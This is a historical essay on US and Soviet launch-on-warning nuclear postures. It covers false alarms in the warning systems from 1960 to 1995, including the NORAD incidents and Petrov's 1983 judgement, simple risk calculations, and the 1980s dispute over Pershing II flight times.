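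Paul Nitze, a former deputy defense secretary with hawkish views on the Soviet Union, thought in 1970 that launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" during an intense crisis. But he also thought the United States might be forced into it if its silos seemed even theoretically vulnerable. He saw two alternatives, which were to acquire a first-strike capability or to give up land-based missiles and rely on submarines. K. Wayne Smith, a National Security Council official, worried that launch on warning could encourage either side to act hastily in a crisis.

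Some opponents of launch on warning used the danger of accidents to argue for the MX, a new, larger missile that the Pentagon wanted to move among thousands of shelters so that Soviet planners could not find it. Schaefer objected to this argument as well. She thought a Soviet attack on the silos was very unlikely, since American submarines and bombers would remain, and she wanted the government to stop treating protecting the silos as a necessity.

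A Pentagon study in June 1978 objected to the burden that launch on warning would place on the president. He and his possible successors would have to know the warning systems thoroughly and be ready to decide in very little time. The government would also need a way to transfer authority quickly to someone who was alive and briefed. The study accepted that the president could decide to retaliate within minutes, but concluded that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". It saw some deterrent value in launch on warning but rejected it as a substitute for making the missiles less vulnerable to attack.

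William Odom, the military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, had a more personal reason for concern. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre connected him to a conference about a possible attack. Odom (1979) wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that one of three radars on the West Coast had reported, with "high confidence", a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The duty officer considered bringing in Brzezinski and Brown, but held off because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom noted that he could have had the president on the line instantly, but could have given him only data too uncertain for a confident decision.

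Five days later he sent Brzezinski a second memorandum and urged him to ask Brown to withdraw the new option. Odom (1979), in *Launch From Under Attack*, gave four reasons:

- The warning system was "just not good enough" to establish that the missiles were under attack. He was even more troubled by the high probability that an enemy would attack and disable the system itself.
- The option was aimed at empty Soviet silos and some conventional military targets. He could not see what it would achieve beyond provoking a major Soviet response.
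- If the president ordered one of the larger attacks a few minutes later, explosions from the first missiles would destroy many of the warheads following them. Planners call this "fratricide".
- News of the option might leak. The government claimed to have a policy of controlling escalation, and the change would look like an admission of strategic inferiority.

Odom's point about sensors was strong but not conclusive. On 3 October the lack of confirmation from a second radar helped stop the alarm from going further, so the system as a whole did better than the radar that raised the alarm. The National Security Archive similarly notes that other sensors helped disprove the false alarm at NORAD that November. But those checks worked in peacetime, with the sensors intact. Odom's concern about an attack on the warning system applies to the situation in which the president would need it.

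The point about empty silos is harder to answer. If the Soviet Union had fired everything, its silos would be empty. If it had kept some missiles back, the Americans would have to work out which silos still held them. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Garwin, 1987* (1987), Garwin himself said he expected the Soviet Union to put its remaining weapons on launch under attack after a first strike, so that American retaliation against the silos would again arrive too late. The supporter and the critic thus agreed that silos were poor targets. The Carter review had recommended a broader set of military targets, but Odom found that the version in the SIOP had little rationale. His second memorandum probably went no further than Brzezinski.

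The vulnerability that justified the option may also have been much smaller than it seemed. According to von Hippel, a Soviet missile had to land within about 1,000 feet of a silo to destroy it. Papers kept by Vitalii Kataev, a Soviet official, later showed that even when the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, its missiles were not accurate enough to threaten the silos in the way Americans had feared. American officials could not have known this in the 1970s, but their fear did not come entirely from neutral intelligence. Von Hippel notes that a panel of outside hawks had pushed the CIA's estimates of Soviet accuracy upwards.

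### Reagan's Directive 13

In July 1980 Carter signed a directive on nuclear strategy that stated launch on warning was not American policy but called for prepared options to fire vulnerable missiles. Burr (2020), in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*, describes this as a concession to Brown. In 1981 President Reagan replaced the directive with National Security Decision Directive 13.

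In Directive 13, the White House's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy*, Reagan kept the policy "not to rely on launching our nuclear forces in an irrevocable manner" on warning of a Soviet missile attack. He also wanted to leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about what the United States would do. Bombers had to be ready to take off on warning.

The wording is careful, because a president who does not rely on launch on warning needs forces that can retaliate without it, but may still use it. In 2019 the Archive thought the sentence seemed to prohibit launching land-based missiles on warning, while leaving launch under attack in place. A year later Burr concluded that it gave some leeway for a rapid launch. Burr's reading fits the text better, especially since the Joint Chiefs of Staff used the two terms for the same thing. A flat prohibition would also have reduced Soviet planners'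 uncertainty if they had learned of it.

The directive did not determine what the military would do with the option. Burr found that the officers in Omaha who wrote the SIOP did not follow presidential guidance, and that no one was responsible for making them follow it. The officers thought civilians did not need to know how the military would preserve the ability to launch quickly. Civilian officials in the Pentagon began to gain some control only in the mid-1980s, and thorough civilian review came after the Cold War.

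General George Lee Butler, who led Strategic Command from 1992 to 1994, later said in an interview that von Hippel quotes that the planners had to destroy 80 percent of the adversary's nuclear forces. They realised that they could not guarantee this if the president waited out an attack, so they built a process that "powerfully biased" the president towards launching before the first warhead arrived. If Butler was right, the United States relied on launch on warning in its detailed planning while its presidents said that it did not.

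### Whether computers would make the decision

Schaefer wrote in 1981 that launch on warning would leave the decision "entirely to machines", but her next sentence said that the version most often considered would let the president or a stand-in answer yes or no. She thought this veto was nearly useless, since nobody could make an informed technical or political judgement in the time available. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, had similarly warned in 1969 of a "preprogrammed President".

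None of the declassified papers that the Archive describes proposes letting a computer give the order. Perez expected the president to respond according to his own assessment, and the 1978 study was about finding a qualified person to make the decision if the president could not be reached. In the Joint Chiefs' definition of launch under attack, the "National Command Authorities", meaning the president and the defense secretary or their successors, order the launch. Parts of the record are still secret, but the available evidence is against the literal claim that machines would decide.

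Officials' public denials mostly concerned policy rather than crew training. In 1970 the American arms negotiator Gerard Smith asked his Soviet counterparts whether governments should fire missiles "solely on the possibly fallible reading of signals" from warning systems. To reassure them about American intentions, he cited a statement by Defense Secretary Melvin Laird, who hoped that no administration or Congress would ever adopt such a strategy. Laird's statement did not rule out training crews to carry it out. The Soviet general Nikolai Ogarkov resented Smith's question and told an American general that, as a military man, he should know the answer.

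William Perry, who had headed Pentagon research under Carter, objected that launch on warning "amounts to turning over the decision to start World War III". Randall Forsberg, a disarmament researcher, told Schaefer she thought the government would never adopt a fully automatic system. She expected it instead to link its procedures for evaluating and answering a warning so smoothly that it could launch under attack.

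Forsberg's version fits the record fairly well. In 1970 a panel reviewing the Defense Department concluded that perhaps no president could be sure of an attack until nuclear explosions were confirmed. A 1981 Pentagon study considered an attack that began with submarine missiles. It found that the first strikes would hit the American command system only 3.5 minutes after the first missile left the water, and that no combination of equipment and procedures would make it possible to assess the attack, decide on a response and order it in that time. The Reagan administration responded by trying to improve communications, without removing the president from the process. The critics were wrong about who would formally decide, but they had good reason to doubt that the decision would involve much thought.

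### Why the posture outlasted the Cold War

Launch under attack was supposed to be temporary. The Pentagon planned to shuttle 200 MX missiles among 5,000 shelters, but Nevada and Utah refused to host them. Fifty of the missiles eventually went into old Minuteman silos, and launch under attack remained in place.

In 1994 Ashton Carter, then an assistant secretary of defense, asked officials to consider eliminating land-based missiles. Von Hippel recounts that the Joint Staff revolted, someone leaked a protest letter to a Senate committee, and a group of generals reprimanded Carter, who dropped the idea. The Los Angeles Times (1997) reported that President Clinton had shifted American strategy from waging a long nuclear war to deterring one, but the missiles remained on alert.

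George W. Bush campaigned in 2000 on taking as many weapons as possible off "high-alert, hair-trigger status" and called the ability to launch within minutes an "unnecessary vestige" of the Cold War. But since 1996 Congress had prohibited the executive branch from taking the missiles off alert on its own authority, so once in office he would have had to win over Congress or challenge the law. Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack but did not end it. The Archive suggests that both presidents may have wanted to avoid a conflict with the Pentagon.

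In *No Launch on Warning*, Phillips proposes keeping the missiles on alert but having the president wait for a report of a nuclear explosion before retaliating. A false alarm produces no explosion, so it could no longer cause a launch. This change would need only new standing orders, whereas taking missiles off alert would require a verification system that both sides accepted. To illustrate the risk, Phillips supposes that one alarm a year carries a 1 percent chance of causing a war, which would make the chance of at least one war over 30 years 26 percent. The drawback of his proposal is that the first explosions could destroy missiles or cut communications before an order got through, which launch on warning was meant to prevent.

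The Biden administration's 2022 policy review took much the same position as Directive 13. In 2024 von Hippel reported that the posture still applied to the Minuteman III and would carry over to its planned replacement, the Sentinel, from around 2030. He also pointed out that test missiles carry a device to destroy them in flight if they go off course, but armed missiles do not, for fear that an enemy might obtain the code. A mistaken launch therefore could not be stopped.

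### Russia and China

Soviet planners considered the same choices as the Americans. According to the National Security Archive, they initially ruled out launch on warning because their sensors were too poor. In 1969 Georgy Arbatov, who ran the main Soviet institute for the study of the United States, nonetheless told an American official that if warned of an attack, both sides would empty their silos rather than wait. The American asked whether this was existing doctrine, and the answer is still disputed.

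During the Carter administration, American intelligence estimated that up to 70 percent of Soviet land-based missiles could launch in about three minutes. State Department analysts thought this made launch on warning feasible. But the missiles may have been designed to launch quickly after a nearby explosion. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, told the Archive that Soviet missiles could survive a strike, wait 90 seconds and then launch in another 60. He argued in 2019 that the Soviet Union did not have a launch-on-warning posture. Blair, however, thought launch on warning became central to Soviet and then Russian strategy as the warning systems improved.

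In October 2018, President Vladimir Putin made remarks at the Valdai Discussion Club, a Russian policy forum, that the Archive reads as a strong indication that Russia would launch a counter-strike on warning. That would make the quality of Russian sensors very important. Phillips wrote in the early 2000s that the satellite network had gaps and that radars had ended up in newly independent countries, so for much of the time Russia would have been depending on one type of sensor.

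There is less evidence on China. Von Hippel argues that the accurate American missiles of 1986 and 1990 made Chinese and Russian silos vulnerable, and that both countries responded by putting many of their missiles on mobile launchers. A country that can hide its missiles has less need to launch them on warning. Phillips wrote that countries with smaller arsenals than the American and Russian ones were not believed to have a launch-on-warning policy, but his judgement is about two decades old and a poor guide to what China would do today.

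## False alarms in the warning systems, 1960 to 1995

Launching on warning is safe only if the warning is reliable. Between 1960 and 1995, American and Russian systems gave several false alarms of missile attacks, and each time people recognised the mistake before anyone fired. The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 are by far the best documented because the government later released its internal memos about them.

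### The moon over Greenland, October 1960

In 1960 the United States was bringing a network of radars into service to watch for missiles coming over the Arctic. On 5 October the station at Thule in Greenland detected the rising moon. Borning recounts that NORAD's system then reported a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9 percent certainty. Nobody had considered the moon when specifying how the system should act.

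A radar measures distance by timing echoes. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds to return, compared with about three hundredths of a second for an object 3,000 miles away. A radar that sends pulses in quick succession can match a late echo to the wrong pulse, which makes the moon seem close enough to be a missile. The 99.9 percent figure was very unreliable because the calculation had left out the possibility of echoes from the moon.

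Officers quickly understood that the report was false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). There is no public minute-by-minute record. In an often repeated story, NORAD's deputy commander asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was and learned that he was in New York for a United Nations meeting. If the story is true, Khrushchev's visit helped officers to dismiss the alarm.

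### How often the American system raised an alarm

By the late 1970s, four command posts shared the job of judging warnings: NORAD in Colorado, the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and its backup in Maryland. If a warning looked ambiguous, the duty officers held a conference call.

Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, describe three levels of call. Duty officers held a "missile display conference" to look at the data. A "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started steps to protect the forces. A "missile attack conference" would have included the president. The two senators had investigated the alarms of June 1980 for the Senate Armed Services Committee, and they published these counts:

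| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Each of the 3,703 routine conferences followed either a real physical signal or a change in how the sensors were set up. The system had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so it also picked up many irrelevant events, such as sources in the atmosphere and on the ground that give off heat like that of a missile motor. Only 147 conferences in 18 months, about 4 percent of the total, dealt with a possible threat to North America. There was about one threat assessment conference for every thousand routine ones. Opponents of launch on warning later cited the alarm figures in court.

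Two of the four threat assessment conferences involved real objects, and the other two followed faults in NORAD's equipment. The radar alarm that woke William Odom on 3 October 1979 came from a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. Odom found the call "chilling" and wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). In March 1980, a Soviet submarine exercise near the Kuril Islands led to another conference because one missile's predicted path included part of North America.

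The senators' figures are least reliable for equipment faults. NORAD officials estimated that computers or communications equipment sent out false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of these errors before June 1980.

### The simulated attack of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979 the warning screens falsely showed a large Soviet attack. The U.S. Space Force traces the false alarm to a test of new warning software at NORAD's headquarters. An off-line backup system was supposed to simulate a third world war for the test, but some of the simulation reached the live displays. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, an account the National Security Archive calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the failure. Before the incident, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for tests but had not received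 the money.

A memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, attached to Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*, gives the official sequence. Officers at NORAD could not immediately tell that the attack was false, and they began the alert procedures. But some satellites and radars also sent data straight to SAC and the Pentagon, where officers noticed within 60 seconds that the data were inconsistent. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have detected them showed nothing. A threat assessment conference dismissed the warning less than six minutes after the first alarm.

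By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the airborne command post from which the president would direct a nuclear war, though without the president on board.

Other accounts differ from Brown's. According to a later posting by the National Security Archive, the screens showed 1,400 missiles and NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the conference had dismissed the threat by minute six. Brown was also arguing that the system had worked as designed, so he may have given Carter a tidier version of events.

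The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns against keeping missiles ready for rapid launch, has written that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Kimball (2019) also describes a full alert of both forces. Brown, however, told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Bomber crews did board their planes in June 1980, so these accounts may have merged the two events.

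Independent sensors were the main reason this alarm was stopped. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) points out that the screens showed a plausible all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missiles. Nobody could have dismissed the alarm from the attack pattern alone.

Brown assured Carter that new rules for connecting the test computer had made a repeat impossible. Four months later, test data entered the system as real data on two consecutive days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) attributes the first error, on 5 March, to a radar computer that processed a simulated target as real, and the second, on 6 March, to an operator in Australia who set a switch to the wrong position. Staff recognised both errors quickly and no forces reacted. Everyone involved in the second test had been notified 72 hours ahead and was on an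 open voice line. The new precautions helped people recognise the test data, although they had not kept it out of the system. NORAD later built a separate site for testing software. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, credited the site with preventing this kind of error.

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The U.S. government replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, was more sympathetic. He wrote in a memo (U.S. Department of State, 1979) that such alerts were not rare and that the "complacency" about them disturbed him. He also asked whether Americans wouldn't worry if the Soviets had a similar alarm.

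### The faulty chip of June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980 a chip in the machine that prepared the messages began replacing some of the zeros with twos. According to Borning, the messages had none of the standard protections against transmission errors.

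On 28 May 1980, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the backup centre in Maryland briefly showed 9,000. Nobody raised an alert, but NORAD started a technical investigation. The fault returned on 3 June for much longer. Pavel Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the sequence of events from conflicting official documents. Times below are for Washington, and some are uncertain by a minute or so.

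| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 02:25 | SAC's screen shows two submarine missiles, then 200 after 18 seconds |
| 02:27 | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 02:29 | SAC's screen has cleared; crews probably receive the order to shut down engines but stay aboard |
| 02:31 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
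| 02:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 02:39 | The Pentagon calls a missile display conference |
| 02:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 02:49 | The Pentagon raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 02:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:54 | NORAD formally reports no attack |
| 02:57 | The threat assessment conference ends |
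| 02:58 | SAC ends its alert |

Officers had reason to doubt the screens because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and the command posts were seeing different attacks. At one point the Pentagon's screen showed 220 missiles as having already landed. NORAD's screen never displayed the false data because it received its information by another route. This made NORAD a useful check, but it also meant that its staff could not see what their equipment was sending to everyone else.

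Hart and Goldwater write that the Pentagon called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation "way too generous". Such a conference set off further alert measures, and the Pacific Command's aircraft took off 11 minutes after NORAD had judged the data false. The conference also began 24 minutes after the first warning of submarine missiles, which would have landed by then. In a real attack, the officers' early judgements would have mattered much more than this formal procedure.

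NORAD then returned its computers to their 3 June configuration to try to reproduce the fault, which reappeared on 6 June. A program meant to catch it failed, and SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again. NORAD judged the warning false within about four minutes, but SAC took 17 minutes to end its alert. Podvig finds this reaction hard to justify, since everyone knew by then that the system was producing errors. Hart and Goldwater considered SAC's 3 June alert prudent, because bombers need to get away within minutes and starting their engines does not send them to attack.

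Brown called the situation "very serious" in the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to Carter. He also worried that after so many false alarms people might ignore a real one. NORAD switched to a backup computer, changed the format of the test messages and gave its staff a display of what they were transmitting. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews. When Brown reported in July that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect chip fail again, Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

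Robert Gates, a later CIA director, recorded the best-known story from this period. He wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, with a phone call at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Expecting everyone to be dead within half an hour, Brzezinski did not wake his wife. He was a minute away from calling the president when Odom told him that other warning systems showed no attack.

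The National Security Archive's 2012 account places the call on 9 November 1979, which fits Gates's mention of exercise tapes. Kimball and the Future of Life Institute's *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* place it on 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, because that alarm began shortly before 2:30 a.m. and Odom is recorded as having monitored the conference call. But Gates heard the story second-hand, and it is hard to fit into the official timeline, in which NORAD said after three minutes that there was no attack.

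### Stanislav Petrov and the Soviet satellites, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from Soviet satellites. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was a software engineer who spent most of his time fine-tuning the system's programs. The system had entered service in late 1982, before it was fully ready. That night it reported one American missile launch, then four more.

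*Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001) offers a likely explanation for the Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983. The satellites viewed the American missile fields at a very shallow angle, so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the sunlight reflected from below. That night the satellite, Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the sun were in line, which happens near the equinox. High clouds over the base could have reflected sunlight towards the satellite from above much of the air that would normally have dimmed it. The next year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same fields from a different angle.

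Petrov decided within five minutes that the alarm was false, and told his superiors so. He reasoned that nobody starts a war with just five missiles, and he knew that the system had flaws. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that ground radars showed nothing. He could not have learned much from this so early, because the radars could detect missiles only in roughly the last 15 minutes of a 30-minute flight. The alarm stopped at his level mostly because of his own judgement.

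Stanislav Petrov reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than the five missiles on his screen, which happened to be the right test for the Soviet false alarm of September 1983. It would not have helped with the American false alarm of November 1979, which showed hundreds of missiles.

Analysts disagree about how much depended on Petrov. Podvig thinks he did the right thing but doubts that he averted a war. The computer had already sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically, and at least three higher command centres would have assessed it. If Podvig is also right that the Soviet Union did not have a launch-on-warning posture, its leaders would at most have issued a preliminary command to ready the forces. Blair thought that leaders with only a couple of minutes to decide would have ordered retaliation if told that an attack was under way.

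Podvig makes a strong case against the claim that Petrov personally prevented a nuclear war. His case is less reassuring about what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm. Petrov's superiors would then have been weighing a computer warning endorsed by an expert, during a very tense year. Investigators later examined Petrov's conduct, and he believed they wanted a scapegoat for a system that had been rushed into service.

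### The Norwegian research rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Russian early-warning radar detected it. The rocket was bigger than those previously launched from the site, and its early flight resembled that of a missile from an American submarine. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crew.

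This alarm reached a higher level of command than any of the American ones. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had, for the first time, used the nuclear briefcase that connects a Russian president to the military command. Continued tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia, and it came down near the Arctic island of Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch. Russia has not published a detailed timeline, and much of what is known about events at the top of the chain of command comes from Yeltsin.

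A second radar would not have exposed the false alarm of 1995, because the Norwegian research rocket was real. Petrov's reasoning that a real attack would involve many missiles was not much help, because military planners feared that a single missile exploding at high altitude could blind the radars ahead of a larger attack. The radar crew needed time to follow the rocket's flight path, and it helped that Russia's relations with the West were fairly good.

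### How close the alarms came to a launch

Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had "in no way" come close to nuclear war in June 1980. Borning, a critic of relying on computers in nuclear command, agreed that the country was "nowhere near" launching its missiles. He thought simultaneous false alarms from satellites and radars were very unlikely in normal circumstances. In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, Huessy uses the senators' findings to argue that claims of a near miss are greatly exaggerated.

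Nothing in the official timelines of the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 suggests that a president was about to decide whether to fire, and no missile attack conference had ever taken place by 1980. But these alarms all came in peacetime. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that officials might have been much jumpier during a serious confrontation, or if a Soviet missile test had coincided with an alarm. The Future of Life Institute notes that the Soviet Union was testing more than one missile a week in the early 1980s.

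Unrelated events can coincide in misleading ways. Borning retells a case from the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. American commanders received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down, and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. The jets were a flock of swans, the fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. One of Eisenhower's aides reportedly feared that the events together might trigger NATO's war plan, which called for a massive nuclear attack.

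An alert on one side could also cause an alert on the other. During a false alarm on 3 June 1980, about 100 B-52 crews started their engines, and Soviet intelligence might have noticed. The Pentagon detected no rise in Soviet readiness, but its officials would not rule out a chain reaction after a future false alarm.

### Illustration 1: how often a warning would be real

Suppose a warning system produces two serious false warnings a year, and the chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 1,000. Over 1,000 years, the system would produce about 2,000 false warnings and one real one, so about 0.05 percent of its warnings would be real.

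If a second sensor never missed a real attack and wrongly confirmed one false warning in 1,000, it would confirm two of the 2,000 false warnings, along with the real one. Even a confirmed warning would be false two times out of three.

These numbers are invented, except for the rate of false warnings, which is close to NORAD's estimate for equipment faults. The calculation uses an average year and assumes that a real attack always produces a warning and that the two sensors make mistakes independently. If the chance of attack in one week of a crisis were 1 percent, and false warnings kept arriving at the usual rate, about one in five warnings that week would be real. Officers would have good reason to take warnings more seriously in a crisis, although most warnings would still be false.

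### Illustration 2: the risk over 40 years

Two false warnings a year make 80 in 40 years. Suppose each has the same chance, q, of passing every check and causing a launch. The chance that people catch all 80 is (1 − q)^80, so the chance of at least one mistaken launch is 1 − (1 − q)^80.

| Chance that one false warning causes a launch (q) | Chance of at least one mistaken launch in 40 years |
| --- | --- |
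| 0.001 | 8% |
| 0.01 | 55% |
| 0.05 | 98% |

This assumes that q is constant and that the warnings are independent. Neither assumption is realistic, since q would be higher in a crisis and engineers fix some faults after they appear. The historical record provides a little evidence about q. If q had been 0.05, the chance of getting through 80 false warnings without a launch would have been only about 2 percent. But the same record would be quite likely if q were 0.001 and unsurprising if it were 0.01, so it does not show which of these is closer to the truth.

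Published figures for the risk of accidental war also depend heavily on judgement. Phillips assumed a risk of 1 percent a year in arguing against launch on warning. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, tried to build an estimate in "Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence" (2008). He considered only crises like the Cuban one, and put the chance of such a crisis ending in world war at between 0.02 and 0.5 percent a year, or about 1 to 18 percent over 40 years. His estimate covers escalation in a crisis, so it does not directly measure the danger from a false alarm in peacetime.

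## Pershing II missiles in Europe and the dispute over flight time

In November 1983 the United States began deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany. They could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes. Soviet officials hinted that they might have to respond by launching their own missiles on warning, or even automatically. Many West Europeans feared that a Soviet computer error could then start a nuclear war on their territory.

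### NATO's decision and the missile

The dispute began with the Soviet SS-20 missile, which entered service in 1976. It carried three warheads and had a range of 5,000 km, enough to hit any point in Western Europe, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Crews could fire it from mobile launchers in minutes, while the older Soviet missiles at fixed sites took two hours to prepare, according to *Dangerously Straining the System* (Maloney, 2015). NATO's land-based missiles in Europe could not reach the Soviet Union. West European governments doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Paris, and they wanted weapons in Europe that would commit the United States to their defence.

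In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles (Congressional Research Service, 1983), starting no earlier than 1983. It also offered to negotiate limits on such weapons with Moscow. The cruise missiles would go to five countries and would take hours to reach their targets. The Pershings would all go to West Germany, and they caused most of the argument about warning time.

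Pershing II replaced a missile with a range of about 400 miles. As the Pershing II warhead fell, it compared live radar images of the ground with a stored map and corrected its course. Borning gives its reported accuracy as 30 metres, close enough for a fairly small nuclear warhead to destroy a buried command post.

Maloney traces the Pershing II design to American studies of 1973 to 1975, before the SS-20 was in service. Underground command bunkers were among the intended targets from the beginning. The SS-20 increased interest in a longer range, which the State Department opposed because it might complicate arms talks. Soviet planners therefore had some reason to see Pershing II as a weapon against their commanders, and not only as a reply to the SS-20.

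### Whether it could reach Moscow, and how quickly

The CIA's *Answer on Pershing II* (1982) gives the missile a nominal range of 1,800 km. The missile's bases at Mutlangen, Neu-Ulm and Heilbronn, in southern West Germany, were 2,020 to 2,040 km from central Moscow. With a range of 1,800 km, it would have fallen more than 200 km short of the city. Maloney cites William Yengst, an American weapons engineer, who wrote that a range of 1,150 miles (about 1,850 km) put Moscow within reach, but that is still too short from those bases.

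Soviet officials had two reasons to distrust this reassurance. According to the CIA memo, the manufacturer had originally claimed a potential range of 2,500 km, and Soviet officials knew about the claim. The launchers were also mobile, and Lübeck, near the East German border, is only about 1,730 km from Moscow. Moving them there was unattractive because it meant taking them some 600 km north and placing them very close to Soviet forces, but a cautious Soviet planner could not assume that Moscow was safe.

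Estimates of the flight time also varied. A Soviet general published the lowest estimate in *Pravda*, and Rothenberg (1982) quotes it in *Research and Analytical Evaluation of the Soviet Union and Modernization of Nuclear Weapons Forces in Europe*.

| Who gave the figure | Minutes | What it measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Major General Simonian, December 1979, in Rothenberg | 4 | Flight to targets on Soviet territory |
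| Caspar Weinberger, US defense secretary, January 1983, in Maloney | 7 or 8 | Flight time, target not stated |
| CIA, December 1982 | 8 to 10 | From first detection at the Polish-Soviet border to impact |
| Borning, 1987 | 12 or less | Launch to impact |

We can check these estimates with a rough calculation. If we ignore the curve of the Earth, a missile on the path that needs the least energy stays in the air for √(2 × range ÷ gravity). That gives about ten minutes for 1,800 km, plus some time while the motors burn, and about seven minutes for the nearest Soviet territory, about 900 km from the bases. Weinberger's figure therefore fits targets near the border better than targets around Moscow. Simonian's four minutes looks far too low, because a missile would have to average 7.5 km a second to cover 1,800 km in that time, almost the speed of a satellite in low orbit.

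The exact flight time made little practical difference. The CIA considered a warning of eight to ten minutes essentially useless to the Soviet Union. In the American system, about that much time would pass before the president began to deliberate.

American submarines in the Arctic Ocean had already been able to strike the Soviet Union with short flight times since the 1960s. Borning argued that Pershing II was new in combining speed with accuracy. The CIA memo suggested that Soviet officials complained about range and flight time partly to cover a deeper worry, that Pershing II could destroy command bunkers, missile silos and warhead stores.

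The 108 Pershings carried one warhead each, so they could not have disarmed the Soviet Union, which had more than a thousand land-based missiles as well as submarines. A decapitation strike against the Soviet leadership was more plausible, because the surviving missiles might then never receive an order to launch.

### Soviet threats, bargaining and practice

In November 1981 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, told the West German magazine *Der Spiegel* that Moscow would have to strike the areas where it thought the missiles were. The following March he threatened to put the United States itself in an "analogous position". Neither of these early threats was about automation, and Rothenberg connects the second with Soviet hints about sending missiles back to Cuba.

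Reports that the Soviet Union might adopt faster nuclear launch began in 1982. Borning cites a *Washington Post* article from April of that year headlined "Soviets said to consider faster nuclear missile launch in crisis", and another from July about a similar warning from a Soviet defence official. On 30 November the Soviet press agency Novosti issued a statement implying that NATO's deployment would force Moscow to adopt launch on warning. Borning attributes a categorical denial in March 1983 to Dmitri Ustinov, the defence minister. But in May the *Washington Post* reported that a Soviet source had warned of "automatic retaliation" against the new missiles.

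The CIA's 1983 paper on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), *Soviet Strategy To Derail US INF Deployment*, interprets the Novosti statement as an attempt to intimidate West Europeans. The analysts thought it had probably backfired, because many governments found it "crude and clumsy". Another US government paper, *Soviet Public Diplomacy on INF* (1983), similarly concluded that Moscow wanted to stop the deployment altogether, not just delay or reduce it.

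In December 1982 Yuri Andropov, Brezhnev's successor, also offered to reduce Soviet medium-range missiles in Europe to 162, the number that Britain and France had, if the Americans deployed none. This meant retiring 250 older missiles and removing 81 SS-20s from Europe. Moscow hoped to influence the West German election of March 1983. The warnings about launch on warning made sense as part of this effort, since their message to voters was that American missiles would make a Soviet mistake more likely.

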